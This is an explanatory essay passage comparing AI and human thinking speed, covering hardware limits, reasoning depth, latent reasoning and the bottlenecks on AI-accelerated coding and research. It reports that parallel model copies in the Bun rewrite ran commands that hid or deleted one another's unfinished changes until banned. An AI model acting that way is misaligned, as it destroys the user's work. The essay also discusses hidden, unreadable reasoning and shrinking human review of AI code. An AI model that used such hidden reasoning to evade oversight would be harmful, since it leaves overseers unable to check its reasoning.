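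Reading is different. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process all of its tokens in parallel.

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most processors keep the weights in separate memory chips and, as *SiFAR* (2026) explains, have to load all of them again for each new token. They use each weight for only a couple of operations before needing the next, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

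*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 chip reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so each pass through the weights takes at least 7 milliseconds and one user gets at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle more than 10,000 tokens per second.

### The memory limit

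*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states the limit as a formula:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these active weights count. Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights of 1 byte each, spread over 16 chips that can each read 4 terabytes per second. Together they read 64 terabytes per second, so

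100 gigabytes / 64,000 gigabytes per second ≈ 1.6 milliseconds

At one token per pass, the model can write at most about 640 tokens per second. The same formula gives 19 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights of half a byte each on a current phone, which is about what phones achieve. This speed is still more than five times as fast as speech.

Chips that share a model also have to exchange results. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. With 100 layers, that adds 0.06 to 0.45 milliseconds to each pass, which lowers the limit in the example to between about 500 and 620 tokens per second.

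Adding chips therefore brings diminishing returns. Davies and colleagues at Nvidia modelled Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, and got 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128, a ninefold speedup from sixteen times as many chips. They concluded that faster memory could raise the speed for such models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

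Real systems can fall well short of these limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's H100 used only 27 per cent of its memory bandwidth, while the much slower L4 used 81 per cent. Most of the H100's lost time was spent waiting for an ordinary processor to launch each small piece of the calculation. This is a software problem, so the gap isn't evidence of a hardware limit.

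### Batches, drafts and memory on the chip

Once a processor has loaded a weight, it can use it for many people's texts in almost no extra time. Companies therefore process requests in batches, which produces more text in total but makes each user wait longer. In the model by Davies and colleagues, 128 chips could give one user 776 tokens per second, or give about 12,000 users 28 tokens per second each. Serving the larger group would produce over 400 times as much text, at one twenty-eighth of the speed for each user.

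*Human-Less LLM Serving* puts the usual target for interactive services at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. This is two to four times as fast as people read, so a service for human readers gains little from going faster. The speeds companies offer are therefore partly a commercial choice.

Drafting gets several tokens out of one pass. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in parallel, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and replaces that one with its own choice. If each guess is right with probability a and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

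(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four guesses that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the model produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. This would raise the example's limit from 640 to more than 2,000 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent drafting. The gain is smallest when the text is hard to predict.

A third approach is to keep the weights on the processor. According to CNA's *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge*, the American company Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with its memory on the chip to reduce delays. Davies and colleagues modelled a hypothetical chip of this kind, which reads 2,250 terabytes per second but holds only 11 gigabytes. Ten of them could store the example's 100-gigabyte model. Reading the weights would take 0.04 milliseconds, and 300 exchanges at 0.8 microseconds each would take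 0.24 milliseconds. The limit would be about 3,500 tokens per second, with most of the delay coming from communication.

On-chip memory helps much less with processing prompts than with generating replies, because prompt processing is limited by arithmetic speed. Cerebras and Nvidia have announced a system in which Nvidia's machines process the prompt and Cerebras's generate the reply.

### Speeds in late 2026

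*Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced a service that runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which is therefore about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras's announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), compares the service with two Anthropic models, and the ratios imply that those models run at about 68 and 150 tokens per second.

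Smaller models run faster. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a small coding model. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives the highest figures, but it is a trade article that partly repeats company claims.

For comparison, 160 spoken words per minute is 3.6 tokens per second, and the average reading speed of 238 words per minute is 5.3.

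| Model and service | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 42 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 210 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (small) | over 1,000 | 280 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras's newest hardware (company claim) | 2,100 to 2,500 | 590 to 700 times |
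| Gemma 4 31B on Groq hardware (small) | up to 3,431 | 960 times |

Models read far faster than they write. The 16 chips in the earlier example could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, according to the specifications that Davies and colleagues use, and each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The system could therefore read at most 180,000 tokens per second, about 34,000 times the human speed. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel would take less than a second, while a person needs seven hours. The actual time would be longer, because no system uses its full arithmetic capacity and a long text also requires comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

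### Why output speed is not thinking speed

*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, defines output speed as the rate at which tokens arrive once the model has begun to send them. This leaves out the wait before the first token, so a model that reasons for a minute before answering can still score well. The company's *Comparison of Models* therefore reports the time to the first token of the answer and the time per task separately.

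For a task that needs no other software or equipment, a rough formula for the speedup is

speedup = human time × tokens per second / tokens written

The table applies it to three cases. The human times and token counts are only examples, chosen to show how much the result can vary.

| Task | Human time | Tokens written | Speedup at 54 tokens per second | Speedup at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equation, short working | 4 seconds | 50 | 4 | 60 |
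| Simple equation, long reasoning | 4 seconds | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Hard puzzle | 1 hour | 20,000 | 10 | 135 |

In the second case, a model that writes 15 times as fast as a person talks takes nine times as long as the person to solve the equation. The model has to write out intermediate results that a person holds in mind, and it may check an answer several times when once would do. The model's speedup is closest to the ratio of output speeds when it and the person have to write out the same steps, as in long multiplication on paper.

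Models also differ in how many turns of reasoning and action they take to finish the same task. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several models on office work from 44 occupations. OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 24 turns per task at its highest setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45 and two of Anthropic's models averaged 60. If every turn took the same time, Astra would finish tasks two and a half times as fast as those two Anthropic models, even if it wrote no faster. But Astra scored slightly lower than Sol, so it may have saved some turns by working less thoroughly.

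### A hundred layers and a hundred steps

The brain has time for about a hundred neural steps in half a second. A forward pass through a leading AI model has a similar limit, because its layers run in sequence and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that there are around 100 of them. Processing more numbers at once within each layer doesn't make that sequence longer.

The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because a layer and a neural step are different units. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids having to define a layer by breaking the calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers and counting the longest chain. Adding up n numbers contributes log₂ n operations to the chain, rounded up. By this method, the longest chain in one pass of Gemma 3 27B, a small model from Google,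 is at most 11,662 operations.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token within it), S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling the width adds 4 operations per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

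Counted the same way, a simple model neuron with 17,500 inputs takes 17 sequential operations, so a chain of a hundred takes 1,700. Beniaguev's networks needed five to eight layers to imitate one real neuron, which might raise the total to between 8,500 and 13,600. This conversion is very rough, but it suggests that the number of sequential operations in a forward pass is of the same order of magnitude as in a half-second thought.

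A forward pass takes much less time than a quick human thought. With one token per pass, it lasts 19 milliseconds at 54 tokens per second and 1.3 milliseconds at 750 tokens per second. By this measure, the model does the sequential work of a quick thought about 30 to 400 times faster. But it may use its steps better or worse than a brain does, so one pass may accomplish more or less than one thought.

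The depth of a pass has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has increased little in recent years, and they found no open model that reasons in writing with a depth above 17,000 operations. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models have become better at long problems mainly by writing more text.

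### How writing removes the limit

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write goes back to the bottom layer for another complete pass, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

The model stores its internal results for each token, but when it processes a later token, each layer can normally read only those from lower layers. A result from layer 40 is available only from layer 41 upwards, so a chain of internal results cannot have more steps than the model has layers. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token, which it then processes from layer 1.

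*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites several proofs that written steps let a transformer solve problems it could not solve otherwise. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that such models can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if the number of steps may grow polynomially with the input's length.

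These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The claim that one pass is too shallow for some of these problems depends on the unproven assumption that some problems have no fast parallel solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. If the assumption holds, a model of limited depth can do only a little of this planning in one pass, however wide it is.

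In the earlier example of repeatedly squaring a 100-digit number, a model with 100 layers can't do a thousand rounds in one pass unless there is a shortcut. But it can write down each result and start the next round from it. At three digits per token, the results alone would take 33,000 tokens, or about ten minutes at 54 tokens per second, not counting the multiplication itself.

### Reasoning without text

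Each token a language model writes from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits (log₂ 131,072), while the internal state of the model's top layer consists of thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore feed that internal state back into the model.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the top layer's state with each written token before the next pass. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation per token. In models with a billion weights, it gave results close to those of standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often shortened the written reasoning. Each pass receives more information from the last, so the model may need fewer passes. The method doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps, since an ordinary model already gets one more pass with each token.

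A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German study of a model with 12 layers, each of which could repeat up to three times. The model did 6.4 per cent better on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. The loops barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store and can't work out by repeating a calculation.

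Models seem to need training with loops to benefit from them. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* repeated the middle layers of two finished models and found no improvement on a broad test of knowledge. One of the models had 27 billion weights in 64 layers, and some settings made it worse.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra, and cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. If these savings carry over to large models, they could reduce response times more than faster chips would. Looping also hides steps that people could otherwise read and check, so some safety researchers objected. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka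 points out that ordinary layers also add hidden computation.

The depth of hidden reasoning can be hard to determine. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google, drafts a block of text and refines all of it over many passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden depth at 1.1 times that of a similar ordinary model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't. The model performs the same number of operations in a row either way, so hidden depth measures how much of the reasoning people can oversee, not how fast the model runs.

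### Clock time on whole tasks

People and AI systems are rarely timed on the same task, because most AI tests measure success and cost rather than speed.

Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra completed the puzzle game Portal by itself in 24 hours. New players usually need about three to five hours, so the model took roughly five to eight times as long as a person. It had to control the game through a screen, as people do, and a model that generates text quickly gains little from that speed if it has to stop and reason about each new view.

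Astra also played Minecraft, a game of building and survival, for 141 hours. It got further than any earlier AI system, but after an explosion destroyed its best equipment, it wasted several hours growing potatoes, a loss that faster output could not make up for.

The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, so a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take those people ten hours. The horizon does not measure the model's speed, because it would be the same whether the model finished such a task in 20 minutes or in 20 hours.

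### Speedups by kind of task

For quick answers, the delay before the first token matters more than the speed of the tokens that follow. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives the usual targets for this delay as half a second to 2 seconds for chat and less than 200 milliseconds for coding and voice. A person can name a picture in about half a second. Hart reports delays below 10 milliseconds on Groq's hardware, which would be 50 times faster than the person, though only for short prompts and small models.

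| Kind of task | Approximate speedup over a person |
|---|---|
| Reading a long text | thousands to tens of thousands, as a calculated limit |
| Writing text without reasoning first | 15 to 200 for leading models, up to about 1,000 for small ones |
| Giving a quick answer | 0.25 to 1 in chat, up to 50 on the fastest hardware |
| Solving a problem with written reasoning | 0.1 to more than 100, depending on how much the model writes |
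| Playing an unfamiliar video game through a screen | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The range for written reasoning comes from the examples above, and the range for games comes from a single game. Still, the speedup for current systems clearly depends far more on the task than on the hardware. Their advantage is greatest in reading, where they process everything in parallel, and it shrinks or disappears when each step depends on the one before.

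## What faster thinking does not speed up

An artificial mind that thinks much faster than a person may still not finish a job much sooner, because most jobs also involve waiting. Chemists wait for reactions, programmers wait for tests to run, and negotiators wait for replies.

### Amdahl's law applied to thought

If thinking takes up a fraction f of a job's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

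1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with faster thinking in place of extra processors. Suppose a job takes ten weeks, nine of thinking and one of waiting for a laboratory. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the nine weeks shrink to an hour and a half, but the laboratory still takes a week. The job finishes 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times sooner. If half of the job is waiting, the same speedup only halves the total time.

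| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The law treats the waiting time as fixed, but a fast thinker may be able to shorten it by planning more. Suppose that ten times as much planning would let the laboratory finish in half a week. A person would have to think for 81 more weeks to save half a week, while the fast thinker would need only about 14 more hours and would finish the job 17 times sooner instead of 9.9. How often extra planning can shorten the wait depends on what causes it.

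### Physical experiments

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), no amount of intelligence can discover what a drug does over decades of use until people have used it for decades.

Many experiments are easier to speed up, because better planning can shorten the search even when each test takes just as long. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals kills a bacterium and each test takes a day. Testing the chemicals one by one takes 500 days on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates each day finds the right one in ten days, as long as the chemicals don't interfere with one another. With enough dishes, a laboratory can test them all separately in one day.

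A simulation could remove even the last day of waiting if known chemistry predicts the result. But a simulation is only as accurate as the experiments it is based on, and a drug trial looks for effects that nobody knows how to predict. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for a disease to develop, but first showing that the sign predicts the disease can take years. More thought can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it does less to shorten the slowest one that remains.

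### Training runs

AI researchers also wait for experiments, most of which consist of training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

Better algorithms shorten training directly. The computing needed to train a language model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. On the same hardware, a training run that took a week in 2019 would take 14 minutes in 2026.

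In practice, developers have trained larger models instead of finishing sooner, and the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers who test only small models may also miss some of the most useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A study of whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

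When an AI does research, its thinking uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### People, networks and machines

A fast thinker can spend less time waiting for people by preparing an answer to every likely reply, or by writing proposals that raise fewer questions. Software can also take over some approvals. But some delays are deliberate. Notice periods and appeals give people time to consider a decision, and as Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't bring forward an election whose date the constitution fixes.

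Network delays are smaller, but a fast mind would notice them more than a person does. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take at least 170 milliseconds through optical fibre. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a person, that would seem like almost three minutes. The mind could send many questions at once or guess the answers, but it could not make the signal travel faster. Engineers can speed up disks, factories and laboratory robots, but building the new equipment takes time.

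### Many copies or one fast thinker

Running a mind faster speeds up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, but running more copies of it does not. Suppose a job needs 1,000 hours of thinking, and 100 of those hours form such a chain. A thousand copies would finish in about 101 hours, because only one can work on the chain at a time. A single thinker a thousand times as fast would finish in an hour, and it could also do the work of a thousand copies by switching between tasks.

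Extra copies are much easier to supply than extra speed, however, because chips produce far more text in total when they serve many users at once than when they serve one at top speed. Companies that want to finish a large job quickly therefore usually run many copies.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such job. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, at most four of which ran at once, with 16 copies of the model in each. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, which would make the translation 33 times faster by the calendar.

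The work suited parallel copies because they could translate the code's 1,448 files separately. But about two minutes after the full translation began, copies were running commands that hid or deleted one another's unfinished changes, and Sumner had to ban those commands.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests. The copies of the AI could not fix a fault until a test revealed it. They also had to wait for the hardware, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and some tests filled the disk and crashed the computer.

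The copies wrote 690 million tokens in total. At about 68 tokens per second, the speed of the released model, a single copy writing without a pause would have needed 117 days. Using up to 64 copies was therefore about 11 times as fast. The actual gain was larger, because a single copy would also have had to stop for tests.

Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, but his team kept checking it. They went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's coding tool was already using the new version, although Bun's latest standard release was still the old one. If a translation by hand had needed the same amount of checking, 66 days or more, the whole job was at most 5.6 times faster, rather than 33 times faster.

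### More code than software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

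| What developers produced | Times as much as without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase.

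Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, so software development has a tighter bottleneck than the law implies. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

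gain = (0.5 × s⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

where s is how many times as much code arrives. With 2.8 times as much code, the stage produces 1.24 times as much. With unlimited code it would produce only 1.26 times as much, whereas Amdahl's law would allow 2. The equal weights are only an example, but the gain has a ceiling whenever human effort has any weight at all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company where this bottleneck was easy to see. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that increase may have had other causes, and the researchers more cautiously estimate AI's effect as a factor of 1.46. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so they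 regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

The company's total pull requests more than tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It kept up largely through automated review, which spread from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

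### The pace of AI research

AI companies have strong reasons to speed up their own research, and they use the newest models first. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce four times as much, though Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain requires that AI left no more than a quarter of the original work at its old speed. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

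AI does best when a program can score the results. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

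Independent estimates of the gain are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But in a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Current tools are much better, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

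Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. They set the first term at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Progress therefore accelerates only if the middle term exceeds 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index makes research more than about 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent, which gives a product of about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow if the number of people and chips stayed fixed.

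They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the gain per point has been rising. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that the evidence is too weak to forecast automated AI research, partly because almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish.

### Slow habits, human review or a real limit

In these studies, output rises less than coding does, but it is unclear how much of the difference will last. People may still be learning to use the tools. At the company with the mandate, developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months. But the models also improved during those months. When He and colleagues tested their method on an invented model release, they found as large an effect as for the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of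 practice from that of better models.

If human review is the main obstacle, companies could remove much of the delay by automating it. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise as human review declined, which suggests that some of the review was unnecessary. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

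A lasting limit could also lie outside the company, because people have only so much time to try new apps and faster coding doesn't give them more. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet.

Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see which shortage slows them more, though they note this would be expensive. A software company could test review in a similar way by randomly assigning some changes to automated checks alone, then tracking those changes and the rest for a year.
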